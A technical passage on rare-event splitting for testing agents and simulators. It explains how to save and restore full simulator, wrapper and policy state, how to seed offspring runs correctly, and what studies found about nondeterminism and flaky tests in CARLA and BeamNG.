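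Even rerunning a PhysX episode from the start can give different results unless the user destroys all scenes and objects and recreates them in the same order, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Sims are no longer deterministic when multi-threading is enabled and rigidbodies overlap*. PhysX reuses internal memory, and data left from an earlier run can change the order in which it processes contacts. The *physics determinism* page of Uninomicon, a community wiki on Unity, gives the same condition for exact repeats in Unity. Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* page adds that the hardware and software version must also be the same, and that PhysX does not guarantee repeatable results for cloth and other soft bodies.

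Bullet, another widely used engine, also keeps contact points between steps, but its Python interface, PyBullet, can save them. `saveState` stores a snapshot in memory, `saveBullet` writes one to disk, and `restoreState` loads either kind. Erwin Coumans, who wrote Bullet, announced these functions in the forum thread *Saving and restoring full state?*. The *PyBullet Quickstart Guide* (Coumans and Bai, 2016) also lists `saveWorld`, which is easy to confuse with them. It writes a script that rebuilds the scene approximately, without the contact points, so it is unsuitable for splitting.

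The newer simulator Genesis World saves a snapshot of the whole scene with `scene.get_state()` and restores it with `scene.reset(state=state)`. Restoring a snapshot also makes it the scene's new initial state. If a tester later calls `scene.reset()`, the scene returns to that snapshot, so an episode that should start from the beginning may start close to failure. Passing the original starting state at every reset avoids this problem.

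### The Arcade Learning Environment and its wrappers

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) runs old Atari games as test problems for learning agents. Its function `cloneState` copies the state of a game in progress, and `restoreState` returns the game to that state. The Stack Overflow question *how to restore previous state to gym environment* describes a typical use, a search that tries moves and returns to the earlier position after each one.

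By default, a snapshot in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) omits the random number generator. Omitting it suits splitting, but the caller can include it. A test of whether the snapshot is complete needs the generator, because otherwise two continuations may differ by chance alone.

ALE also has an option that makes the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of performing the new one. When this option is on, the previous action is part of the full state, and the tester should check that a restore preserves it. The positions of the paddle controllers are also easy to miss. NelsonAU's modified version of the code, *Fork of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE)*, makes them available because a complete observable state requires them.

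The Python code around the emulator holds more variables. The Atari wrapper in Shimmy, a package that adapts simulators to Gymnasium, seeds both ALE's random number generator and a NumPy generator that decides how many frames an action lasts. A copy made inside ALE cannot contain the NumPy generator.

Gymnasium's time-limit wrapper also keeps its own count of steps. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps, the branch point is at step 600, and the parent has run to the limit. Restoring only the emulator leaves the counter at 1,000, so the offspring ends after one step. Almost no offspring would reach the next level, and the estimate would be far too low. This happens with any simulator behind such a wrapper, including MuJoCo.

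### Simulators written as pure functions

Brax, MJX and Waymax use JAX, a numerical library that encourages programmers to write pure functions. A pure function computes its result only from its arguments and changes nothing else. One step of the simulation takes the old state and an action and returns a new state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

The old state remains available, so saving it only requires keeping a reference to it. To make a thousand offspring, the tester repeats the state a thousand times along a new array dimension and advances all the copies together. JAX computes random numbers from explicit keys, which are small arrays. If the state contains the key, each copy needs its own new key before it continues.

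This design removes most hidden variables, but the code around the simulator can still add some. Brax, a physics engine for training agents, includes a training wrapper that resets each environment to its initial state as soon as an episode ends. Unless the tester removes this wrapper, the state they read after a failure may already be the start of a new episode.

In Waymax, Waymo's driving simulator, the state contains the recorded traffic of a real scene, the simulated movements so far and the current time step. Programs that control individual cars can have their own state, which the tester must save separately. If the other cars only follow their recorded paths and the driving policy is deterministic, a copied episode has no randomness after the branch point.

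Pure functions also do not guarantee identical results on a graphics processor, where the order of additions can vary between runs and change the last digits. In *Mujoco MJX stepping is not reproducible for some models*, GitHub user KamatMayur (2024) repeatedly reset and simulated models, including a humanoid supplied with MJX. Ordinary MuJoCo gave the same result every time, but MJX never did. This is one user's report, from one graphics card and an older version, but it shows that testers should check repeatability on their own machine even if the code contains no hidden state.

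### CARLA and other game-engine simulators

CARLA, a driving simulator, runs inside the Unreal game engine. The Python interface of its 0.9 releases has no function that restores the full state of an episode in progress. A `WorldSnapshot` object records the position, velocity and acceleration of every vehicle and pedestrian at one moment, but the tester can only read it. The recorder writes a whole episode to a file and can play it back from a chosen time, but when playback ends, CARLA's autopilot takes over the vehicles and the pedestrians stop.

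A tester could try to restart a simulation from these parts by restoring each vehicle's recorded position and velocity. This leaves out how fast the wheels were turning, how far the suspension was compressed, and what CARLA's traffic manager had planned for each car. A car set to 20 metres per second with its wheels stationary would skid at first, as if its brakes had locked. If the episode repeats reliably, replaying it from the start is the safer way to get exact branch points in CARLA.

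Other programs built on game engines can save state better if a separate physics engine handles the motion. URLab's *UMjSimulationState* is a component for Unreal that stores the vector from `mj_getState`, along with a code for the parts of the state it contains. Restoring it brings back the MuJoCo physics exactly, if the tester has selected all the necessary parts. The vector doesn't include animations, timers and game scripts that run in Unreal, so these need to be saved separately.

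### Agents that act in software

Some agents work in a terminal, a web browser or an office program, where no simulator object holds the state. In these cases, the tester can copy the running programs or the whole computer they run on.

The simplest way to copy a running process is with the operating-system call fork. The two processes share memory until one of them changes it, so the copy is fast. However, the copy contains only the thread that made the call, so a program that relies on several threads usually cannot continue from it. On Linux, CRIU can save a process to disk with all its threads and child processes and continue it later. It saves memory and the list of open files, but not their contents. If one of the offspring edits a file, later offspring will start with the edited version unless the tester also restores the file.

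A container packages a program with the files it needs. The command `docker commit` saves a container's changed files but not its running processes, so the agent would have to restart and might lose its place in the task. A container checkpoint combines a process snapshot with a copy of the files. A virtual-machine snapshot saves the memory, processor state and virtual devices of an entire simulated computer, usually with its disk. Saving data in a graphics processor's memory needs separate support in all of these cases.

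Restoring a snapshot does not reset remote services. Suppose an agent handles refunds through an outside payment service, and the rare failure is a refund to the wrong customer. The tester saves the machine just after the agent has opened the wrong account. The first offspring issues the refund. When the second tries to, the service reports that the customer has already received the money, and the agent stops. The second would also have issued the refund if the first had not run, so it no longer follows the nominal model and the estimate comes out too low. The tester can prevent this by running a copy of the payment service inside the snapshot.

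Clocks cause similar problems. If the tester restores Monday's snapshot on Tuesday, the restored machine may still show Monday's time, and outside services may reject its requests. If the clock jumps forward, login sessions expire and waiting programs time out at once. The agent then encounters errors that an uninterrupted episode would not have produced. A simulated clock inside the test environment avoids both problems.

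Open network connections fail for another reason. Both ends of a connection count the data they have exchanged, and ten copies of one machine cannot all continue the same count with the same server. The tester can close connections before saving and let the agent's software reconnect. If reconnecting could affect what the agent does, every episode should reconnect at that point, even if the tester doesn't copy it.

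The time needed to save and restore state depends mainly on how much memory has to be copied. At 2 GiB per second, a machine with 4 GiB of memory takes two seconds to save and two to restore. In the earlier six-level example, where runs averaged two seconds, this would raise the overhead factor $f$ to about 1.9. If an agent's runs averaged two minutes, $f$ would be only about 1.02. Copying only the memory that has changed can reduce this time.

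### Testing whether a snapshot is complete

The *Restoring the MuJoCo State* tutorial suggests a quick check that saves the state, runs five steps, restores the state, reads it out again and compares the two arrays. This confirms that the restore has put the saved numbers back, but it cannot reveal a missing component, because neither array contains it, so a snapshot of positions alone would pass. The comparison also uses `np.allclose`, which accepts small differences.

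A stronger test builds on the earlier idea of comparing a restored run with the uninterrupted one.

1. Run an episode to a branch point. Save the snapshot, along with the state of every random number generator.
2. Continue the episode without interruption. At each step, record the state, the sensor readings, the agent's action and the score, without rounding.
3. Run an unrelated episode in the same process, with other seeds and other physical parameters.
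4. Restore the snapshot and the generators, and continue with the same inputs as in step 2.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a different unrelated episode.
6. Compare the two restored runs bit by bit, then compare them with the uninterrupted run.

The unrelated episodes overwrite anything that the snapshot does not restore. Without them, a friction value missing from the snapshot would still be in memory from the original run, and the test would wrongly pass. During real splitting, hundreds of other episodes may run between the save and the restore.

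If the two restored runs differ, either the simulator is not deterministic or state from the unrelated episodes has leaked into them. The tester can find out which by restoring the same snapshot in two new processes. If those runs agree, the cause was probably a leak. If the restored runs agree with each other but not with the uninterrupted one, the restore probably sets a missing variable to the same default every time, as in the example where every aircraft came back healthy. The first step at which the records differ often points to the cause. A difference in the first sensor reading suggests stale values, while tiny initial differences in a contact force suggest a warm start or a contact cache.

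In a simulator that is not deterministic, the tester can make 19 restored runs and check whether the uninterrupted run differs most from the rest, for instance by having the largest average distance from the other runs. If the snapshot is complete and the random variation is independent from run to run, the probability of this is 1 in 20, and the probability of it happening at each of three separate branch points is 1 in 8,000.

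Even in a deterministic simulator, the test can miss errors. It cannot detect a missing variable that has no effect before the episode ends, such as a timer that would have gone off later, but that variable could matter in an offspring that takes a different course and lasts longer. A snapshot taken while no objects are touching may pass even if the simulator loses its contact cache, so the tester should include branch points with contact and some from the highest levels reached. Passing on one computer does not show that a snapshot will continue correctly on another machine in a cluster. The test repeats the same random numbers, so it cannot show whether offspring will receive new ones when they should.

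## Random seeds and stochastic policies at the branch point

To give offspring new random numbers, the tester has to know where the randomness in an episode comes from. It usually comes from several sources, and a restart has to treat each one differently.

| Source | Example | Time of the draw | After a restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | Starting positions, road friction | Start of the episode | Keep |
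| Hidden properties | A faulty instrument, an aggressive driver | Start, or first appearance | Keep |
| Disturbances | Gusts of wind | Every step | New numbers |
| Sensor noise | Error in a distance reading | Every step | New numbers |
| Other actors | A pedestrian's decision to cross | Each decision | Keep past decisions, redraw later ones |
| Action sampling | A language model's choice of words | Every action | New numbers |
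| Libraries, operating system, hardware | Thread timing, a seed taken from the clock | Often unknown | New numbers, if the tester can set them |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. TensorFlow's stateful random functions, for example, choose a random seed if the programmer sets none. In *Multiple streams with recurrence-based, counter-based, and splittable random number generators*, L'Ecuyer, Nadeau-Chamard and colleagues (2021) also describe physical devices, such as thermal noise diodes, that Linux programs can read through `/dev/random`. They advise against using these for simulation because nobody can repeat the sequence. Hardware noise doesn't bias splitting, since offspring need new numbers. However, Linux feeds this noise into a software generator in memory, and a virtual-machine snapshot copies that generator. Ten copies of one machine may then read the same random numbers until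 the system adds fresh noise.

### What to redraw and what to keep

After the branch point, the simulator must draw new random numbers, but it must keep any values it has already drawn that still affect the run. *Analysis and simulation of rare events for SPDE* (2014) gives the same rule for physical systems with random forcing, copying the path up to the level and resampling the rest under the original dynamics. A driver's type, like the hidden instrument fault, must stay the same after a restore, but a reset function that takes a new seed often rebuilds the traffic and draws the type again.

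Some quantities are partly old and partly new. A simple model of gusts is

$$w_{t+1} = 0.95\,w_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $w_t$ is the wind at step $t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise. The tester keeps $w_t$ and redraws only the noise. Resetting $w_t$ to zero would end a gust that may have brought the aircraft to the level in the first place.

Other simulators compute a whole wind field from one seed and look up the wind at the aircraft's position. That seed acts like a physical parameter, so it belongs in the snapshot. Changing it would replace the wind around the aircraft in mid-flight.

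A simulator may also have drawn a random value that has not yet affected anything. Suppose it draws the time at which a pedestrian will step into the road at the start of the episode, uniformly between 0 and 20 seconds, and the pedestrian is still on the pavement when the simulation branches at 8 seconds. Keeping the planned time is correct, but all offspring then share it. Redrawing it between 8 and 20 seconds for each offspring makes them more varied, and is also correct provided that nothing else in the episode has depended on it. Redrawing it between 0 and 20 seconds is wrong, because 40% of the new times would already have passed.

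Many random number generators produce a block of numbers at once and keep the unused ones for later. If the snapshot includes these unused numbers, all offspring begin with the same few numbers even after reseeding, so the tester should discard them.

### Streams, counters and keys

An ordinary pseudorandom generator computes each number from a stored state, which it then updates. If the whole simulation shares one generator, an agent that samples one extra action changes every later wind gust. The estimate remains correct, but the tester can't change one source of randomness while holding the others fixed.

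Separate streams of random numbers solve this problem. *An Object-Oriented Random-Number Package with Many Long Streams and Substreams* (L'Ecuyer, Simard and colleagues, 2002) presents software that divides a very long random sequence into streams, and each stream into substreams. The tester can give each source of randomness its own stream and each run its own substream.

This also lets a tester check that offspring receive new random numbers. The tester restores the same snapshot twice, changing only the substream for the wind. The gusts in the two runs should differ from the first step onward, while the sensor noise should start with the same numbers. If the gusts are identical, the offspring are using the same random numbers for the wind.

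Simulations sometimes share random noise deliberately. In *Probing rare physical trajectories with Lyapunov weighted dynamics*, each copy of a physical system has a companion that starts a small distance away and receives the same noise, so the distance between them shows how fast their paths diverge. When a pair is copied, each new pair continues with its own noise.

Salmon, Moraes and colleagues, in *Parallel Random Numbers* (2011), describe counter-based generators, which need no stored state. The $n$th number is

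$$x_n = b_k(n),$$

where $b_k$ is a function that scrambles the counter $n$, and the key $k$ selects the stream. A program can compute any number without computing the ones before it. Two of these generators, Threefry and Philox, are now the defaults in several systems, according to *Randompack* (2026).

Salmon and colleagues suggest building the key and counter from quantities the simulation already has, such as an object's number and the current time. A restarted run then continues with the right random numbers, without needing a saved generator state. This works for resuming an interrupted simulation but fails for splitting, because all offspring of a snapshot have the same object numbers and the same clock, so they would all receive the same random numbers. The key must also include a number that identifies each offspring.

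Key splitting derives new streams from old ones. JAX's design note defines it, in simplified form, as

$$\text{split}(k) = \big(h(k,0),\,h(k,1)\big),$$

where $h$ is a hash function, which scrambles its inputs into a new number. The program can give one new key to each copy, and each copy can split its own key again later. Random samples from the key $k$ are $h(k,1), h(k,2)$ and so on, so the first sample is the same number as the second new key. A program should therefore use a key either for splitting or for sampling, but not both. Using the same key twice for sampling returns the same values.

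Splitting keys is useful when branches multiply unpredictably on many processors, because a central program that hands out the next free seed would give different results whenever the processors finished in a different order. L'Ecuyer and colleagues recommend assigning streams by their role in the simulation, never by processor or thread. This is simple with fixed effort, because the stage and run number already identify every run.

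The statistical quality of these generators is unlikely to be the weak point. Salmon and colleagues found no failures for Threefry and Philox in BigCrush, a battery of 106 statistical tests. *Assessing the Stochastic Properties of Modern Pseudo-Random Generators for Parallel Computing* (2026) reports a success rate of about 70% for Philox on the same battery, but describes it as very good. The result depends on what counts as a failure. Salmon and colleagues count only results with a probability below about $10^{-10}$. If probabilities below 0.001 or above 0.999 counted as failures, even a perfect generator would pass all 254 of the battery's checks only about 60% of the time, assuming the checks were independent.

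*Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) found that NumPy's version of the Philox random number generator advances its counter before producing a number, while PyTorch's lets the user set only the key and half of the counter. A generator state saved in one library therefore may not continue correctly in the other.

### A seeding scheme

The following scheme for fixed-effort splitting derives every key from one recorded number, the master seed.

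```
master = 48151                    # choose once and write in the log

for k in 1..m:                    # stages
    if k > 1:
        picker  = generator(hash(master, k, "parents"))
        parents = N copies of the saved states from stage k-1,
                  spread evenly, with picker choosing the extras

    for i in 1..N:                # runs, in any order
        if k == 1:
            start_episode(generator(hash(master, k, i, "start")))
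        else:
            restore(parents[i])   # simulator, wrappers and policy
            discard_unused_random_numbers()

        for s in ["wind", "sensors", "traffic", "actions"]:
            stream[s] = generator(hash(master, k, i, s))

        run until level k or the end of the episode
        if the run reached level k: save its state as (k, i)
        log k, i, the parent and the highest score
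```

The program must reseed after restoring a snapshot, because any old generators in the snapshot would otherwise overwrite the new ones. It should also list the saved states by run number, since their order of arrival may change between experiments. With a deterministic simulator, the same master seed then reproduces the whole experiment on any number of processors. The tester can also repeat a single suspicious run from its saved parent. JAX's `fold_in` and NumPy's `SeedSequence` can combine the numbers into keys if each name is replaced with a number.

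In adaptive splitting, $k$ is the round and $i$ is the place of the replacement run. The choice of parents still needs its own generator.

The hash protects against overlapping seeds. Suppose the tester instead uses $\text{master} + 1{,}000k + i$ and repeats the experiment with master seeds 1, 2 and 3. With 1,000 runs per stage, the first stages of experiments 1 and 2 share 999 episodes. The estimates will agree far more closely than independent ones would, so the tester will underestimate the error.

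Two hashed keys may also coincide by chance. According to L'Ecuyer and colleagues, the probability of at least one match among $s$ random keys from $r$ possible values is about $s^2/2r$, as long as this is small. For 6,000 runs with five streams each, the probability is about 10% with 32-bit keys and 1 in 40 billion with 64-bit keys. A single match would hardly matter, because it affects only two of the 30,000 streams.

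### What happens when levels share seeds

Systematic reuse is much more harmful. Suppose an aircraft moves from each level to the next only if the next gust is among the strongest 10%. With independent gusts, six levels and 1,000 runs per stage, this is the earlier example with a failure probability of $10^{-6}$. Each run begins with the first number of its stream.

| Seeds in later stages | Average estimate | Typical error, relative to the true value |
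|---|---|---|
| New for every run and stage | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 23% |
| The same list, 1 to 1,000, at every stage | $1.14 \times 10^{-6}$ | 67% |
| Each offspring receives its parent's seed | 0.1 | A factor of 100,000 |

In the second row, the same seeds produce strong gusts at every stage. If 11% of runs succeed at the first stage, 11% succeed at every later stage too, and the estimate is $0.11^6$, which is 77% too high. In the third row, every offspring meets the same strong gust that carried its parent to the level, so all of them succeed.

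The bias can also go the other way. In adaptive splitting, a program that assigns seeds by position may give each replacement run the seed of the discarded run it replaces. The replacement then receives the same weak gusts that stopped the discarded run.

In a realistic simulator, the same gusts have different effects at different branch points, so the errors would usually be smaller and harder to spot. Salmon and colleagues state the general rule that a program must not improperly reuse a key-counter pair. They attribute a known error in molecular-dynamics software to not saving and restoring the generator's state properly.

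### The policy's memory

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Most policies use more than the current observation, and any information they keep from earlier steps is part of the full state.

Atari agents are a simple example. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that receive a stack of recent frames so they can tell which way objects are moving. The stack is in the code around the emulator, so restoring only the game leaves it unchanged. The agent would then see the last frames of some other episode followed by the first frame of this one, and objects would appear to jump across the screen. With a stack of four, the error disappears after four new frames, but by then the agent may have made a fatal move.

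Errors in other kinds of memory can last longer. A recurrent neural network carries numbers from step to step that may hold information from minutes earlier. Many controllers contain an integrator, which is a running sum of past errors. A drone hovering in a steady wind might depend on its integrator to keep it tilted by five degrees. If a restore sets the integrator to zero, the drone levels out and drifts about 43 centimetres downwind in the first second, unless the rest of the controller reacts. A filter that estimates position from noisy sensors needs both its estimate and its uncertainty restored. If the restored uncertainty is too high, the filter gives the next reading too much weight.

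Planners often start from their previous plan. If a planner has only 50 milliseconds for each decision, clearing that plan may make it choose a worse action just after the branch point. An agent that keeps learning during the episode changes its network weights, so the snapshot must include those too.

A language model's main memory is its context, the text it receives before each reply. This includes instructions, earlier messages and the results of tool calls. Some agent programs shorten a long context by asking the model for a summary. The tester should save that summary, because a new one might omit a warning in the original. Models also cache intermediate calculations to save time. The tester can discard this cache because the model can recompute it from the context, apart from rounding differences. If a provider keeps part of the conversation or the model's reasoning on its own servers,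 the tester needs a way to continue from that stored point.

### Where the variation between offspring comes from

If the policy samples its actions, offspring can differ even in a deterministic environment. This sampling is part of the nominal model if the agent will also sample when people use it. Testers sometimes switch it off to get repeatable results, but that changes the agent under test. An agent that deletes the wrong file in one of every 10,000 attempts when sampling might never do so if it always took its most likely action. On the other hand, Machado and colleagues note that Atari agents tend to score better when they occasionally act at random.

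A deterministic policy causes no problem in a noisy environment, because the copies take the same first action but then diverge as they receive different gusts or sensor readings.

If both the policy and the environment are deterministic, any uncertainty comes from the start of the episode. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, even the starting state was always the same. A fixed deterministic agent therefore had the same outcome every time, so one episode was enough to show whether it failed.

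### Sticky actions change the failure rate

Sticky actions, an option in the Arcade Learning Environment, would make copies of a deterministic game diverge. At each frame, the environment repeats the previous action with probability $\varsigma$, which Machado and colleagues recommend setting to 0.25. They introduced the method to distinguish agents that react to the game from agents that have memorised a sequence of moves.

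In their experiments, sticky actions cut the Asterix score of the Brute, a program that follows the best sequence of actions it has found so far, from 6,909 to 308. A neural-network agent's score fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. *Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions typically lower the scores of two neural-network agents, though they sometimes raise them. The researchers trained and scored these agents under the same conditions, so the results don't show how noise affects an agent that has already been trained. The scores are also averages, which may hardly change even if a rare failure becomes much more common.

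Noise from sticky actions can strongly affect a failure rate. For example, suppose an agent always dodges an obstacle in time without this noise, but would crash if its move came three or more frames late. Sticky actions cause such a delay with probability $\varsigma^3$.

| Stickiness $\varsigma$ | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 64 |

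Splitting could estimate any of these probabilities correctly, but only the first is a probability in the original game. The others depend on a number the tester chose, and matter only if the nominal model includes similar delays in the controls.

The type of noise also matters. In Q\*bert, one wrong move can send the player off the edge of a pyramid. Machado and colleagues point out that sticky actions let the agent cancel a move before landing near the edge, while a fixed random delay would force it to continue. Another common method starts each game with a random number of idle frames. This varies the starting state but leaves the rest of the game deterministic, so copies started from a later branch point would still play out identically.

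*Simulating rare events in dynamical processes* (2011) describes adding a small amount of noise to deterministic physical systems so that copied systems can explore more of the possible trajectories. A tester could also add noise to search for dangerous situations, but the frequency of failures in that search would not be the original system's failure rate.

### Hosted models without a dependable seed

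Many agents use a language model on a company's servers, where the tester has no access to the random number generator. In its guide to the seed setting, OpenAI promises only a "best effort" at repeatable output. Each reply includes a fingerprint of the server configuration, which may change a few times a year. Microsoft warns that replies can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI's newer Responses interface has no seed setting and that the setting is marked as deprecated in the older interface.

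A tester can restart from a snapshot even if the model's interface doesn't accept a seed. The tester restores the environment, sends the saved context and lets the model sample a new reply. If the interface does accept a seed, the tester should leave it unset or use a different one for each request. Test software that stores replies to save money may also give all offspring the same first reply, because they all send the same first request.

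The model's version, like the simulator's software, must not change during the experiment. Logging the version and any fingerprint helps detect updates by the provider, although a changed fingerprint does not necessarily mean the model behaves differently.

Replay is much harder because the rerun has to reproduce every reply before the branch point. Even if each reply had a 99% chance of matching the original, a rerun would match all of the first 50 replies only about 61% of the time. At 95% per reply, that falls to about 8%. A saved context avoids this problem because it already contains the earlier replies as text.

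## Repeated-run experiments on simulators and policies

In a repeated-run experiment, the tester runs a simulator many times with the same start, inputs and seeds, then compares the resulting episodes. If they differ, the simulator is not deterministic, which makes replay unreliable. Several research groups have run such experiments on driving simulators, and their results vary widely, even for the same simulator.

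### A thousand repeats in CARLA

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of six scenarios at a T-junction in CARLA 0.9.6, each run 1,000 times. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints 10 cm apart. There was no driving agent, so any differences between runs came from the simulator and its built-in controllers. CARLA ran in synchronous mode, in which it waits for the test script before each update, with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds. The researchers also ran other programs alongside it to load the processor and graphics card by up to 95%.

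They recorded the position of each car and pedestrian every 0.1 seconds and calculated its standard deviation across the repeats. The table gives the largest standard deviation for any car or pedestrian at any moment. The last column excludes data from after a collision and all runs at more than 75% load.

| Scenario | Largest deviation, all runs | Before any collision, load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
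| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian, second car nearby | 59 cm | 1.5 picometres |
| Two pedestrians, no collision | 0.56 picometres | 0.56 picometres |
| Two pedestrians collide | 0.56 picometres | 0.56 picometres |

A picometre is a trillionth of a metre, so the pedestrians repeated their movements almost perfectly. The researchers had set 1 cm as the largest acceptable deviation. Deviations exceeded this limit at every load in the two scenarios where a car hit something, but only above about 75% load in the two where cars avoided a collision.

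Collisions also affected cars that were not involved. At 25% load, the car that hit the pedestrian began to vary between runs immediately after the impact, and the second car began to vary about five seconds later. If the failure under study is the first collision, splitting stops each episode before this happens. But if the failure develops after a first collision, such as a pile-up that starts with a light bump, many branch points will lie in the part of the episode that CARLA 0.9.6 repeats least consistently.

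The standard deviation can hide rare differences. In an earlier trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed to within $10^{-13}$ cm, and the other three deviated by more than about 10 cm. Three runs that end 10 cm from the other 997 give a standard deviation of only 0.55 cm, which is within the 1 cm limit. The standard deviation can also understate the distance between runs. If half the runs end in one place and half in another, a standard deviation of 59 cm means that the two places are 118 cm apart. A tester should therefore also count the runs that leave the common path and record the largest distance between runs.

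### Rounding, execution order and load

Chance and colleagues argue that rounding errors, which people often blame for differences between runs, do not by themselves make a simulator non-deterministic. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In ordinary double precision, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. But a program that adds the numbers in the same order on the same hardware makes the same error every time, so something else has to change the order before rounding can make runs differ.

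Parallel computing can make repeated runs of a simulation differ. If several threads calculate the forces on a car and the program adds each force as it arrives, the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first. Rounding may then change the last digit of the sum, and a collision or a busy junction can magnify that difference until a car takes another path.

Variable time steps are a separate cause of differences between runs. Many game engines set the length of each step to the time the last frame took to compute. Suppose a car brakes from 20 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared, and the engine treats its speed as constant within each step. The car should stop after 25 metres, but it stops after 25.5 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds and after 25.2 with steps of 0.02 seconds, so a faster computer could turn a collision into a near miss. Chance and colleagues fixed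 the step, which rules out this explanation for their results.

The effect of load suggests that thread scheduling contributes to the variation, since other programs interrupt the simulator at unpredictable moments. Giving the simulator a higher priority at 75% load reduced the variation significantly, but not to the level on an otherwise idle machine. Tying the simulator to a single processor core reduced the variation by only 2%. Unreal Engine's settings for more deterministic behavior made no significant difference in a preliminary study. Chance and colleagues suspect that scheduling is a major cause, but they did not record the order in which threads ran, so this remains a hypothesis.

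Forcing threads to run in a fixed order slows a simulator down. The debugger rr, for example, runs all of a program's threads on one core so that it can repeat their order exactly. A simulator that normally keeps eight cores busy could take up to eight times as long under such a rule. Testers who restart from snapshots have little reason to accept this slowdown, because noise that is independent from run to run does not bias their estimate, though it may be worthwhile for replay.

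Physics engines on graphics processors have the same problem on a larger scale, because they may add thousands of numbers in parallel. This may explain the user report on MJX described earlier. Such engines also make repeats quick to run, since a tester can start 4,096 identical copies in one batch, give them the same actions and compare them after each step. But the copies share one launch of the program, so the tester should also compare separate launches, different batch sizes and different graphics cards, any of which may change between the original episode and its replay.

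### How often the verdict changes

Small differences in position matter less if the episode still ends the same way. Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the test or the program. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common such tests are in CARLA and in another driving simulator, BeamNG. They ran each test ten times, in synchronous mode and with the random seeds fixed where the simulators allowed it. The table shows the share of tests that both passed and failed across the ten runs.

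| Simulator and driver | Lane keeping | Distance to other cars | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver in traffic | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty one-lane road | 0.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

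The Transfuser row comes from 100 tests, and each of the other rows comes from 1,000. Transfuser uses a single neural network to turn sensor data into driving commands. Pylot combines several networks with a conventional controller, which Amini and colleagues think corrects some of the small errors.

They also conclude that BeamNG is more prone to flaky results than CARLA. However, each simulator used its own built-in driver, so the experiment does not fully isolate the simulator's effect. They also could not fix the types of the other cars in BeamNG, so some of its repeats may not have had identical inputs. Flakiness also depends on the test scenario. With the same simulator and driver, lane-keeping verdicts were almost stable on the empty one-lane road, although that set-up had a different road layout as well as no traffic.

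Few of the differences came from obviously broken physics. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky CARLA tests and found one in which the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11 others, cars became unstable, for example by suddenly turning in circles. In the remaining 28, the driving was plausible but differed slightly between runs. For example, a car hit another in some runs and missed it in others.

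A tester who discards flaky tests would also lose these cases. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its test cases were flaky and were left out of the dataset. Leaving them out is reasonable when training a program to predict verdicts, but it would distort an estimate of the failure rate. Tests close to the line between passing and failing are the most likely to change their verdict, and they may account for much of the failure probability.

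Keeping only the worst of several runs distorts the estimate in the other direction. Amini and colleagues compared a random search that ran each test once with one that ran each test ten times and kept the worst score. For Pylot's distance to other cars, the single-run search found 19 failing tests and the repeated search found 66. Keeping the worst score is a sensible way to look for failures, although it takes ten times as many simulations. It would badly overestimate the failure probability, because a test that fails in 10% of runs fails at least once in ten runs 65% of the time.

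### Later CARLA versions and MetaDrive

In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) tested CARLA 0.9.10.1 with TransFuser++, a more recent neural-network driver. They cut the 25 long routes of a public benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each one ten times. In 40 scenarios (31.3%), the number of safety violations of at least one type differed between runs. This criterion is looser than a changed verdict, because it includes scenarios with one collision in one run and two in another.

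In one of the 40, the car drove through a street barrier in every run because of a software bug. Its path looked the same each time, yet CARLA reported between zero and five collisions. The researchers suspect a fault in the collision sensor, which could report several collisions in a single frame. If a splitting experiment used that sensor to define failure, some of its failure rate would come from the fault. Computing collisions from the recorded positions would avoid this.

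In other scenarios the driving changed between runs. At a four-way stop, the car sometimes passed another car safely, sometimes hit it, and sometimes ended up in a deadlock with it. The researchers think slight differences in the cars' positions led to these outcomes.

A follow-up by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used CARLA 0.9.15 and 220 shorter scenarios of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous event. Each scenario was run ten times. By the same criterion, 96 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky, and 46 of them had three or more different outcomes. The scenarios and the version of the driver had changed too, so the increase from 31.3% does not show that CARLA became less repeatable. Collisions with other vehicles and driving too slowly for the surrounding traffic varied most, while the counts for red lights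 and stop signs hardly changed.

The researchers also compared the sensor readings and driving commands step by step. All 220 scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations. This suggests the problem usually begins when CARLA sets up the scenario, and better initialisation could make the simulator much more repeatable. But the observations include camera and lidar data, so the comparison cannot show whether the cars started in slightly different places or only the sensor readings differed.

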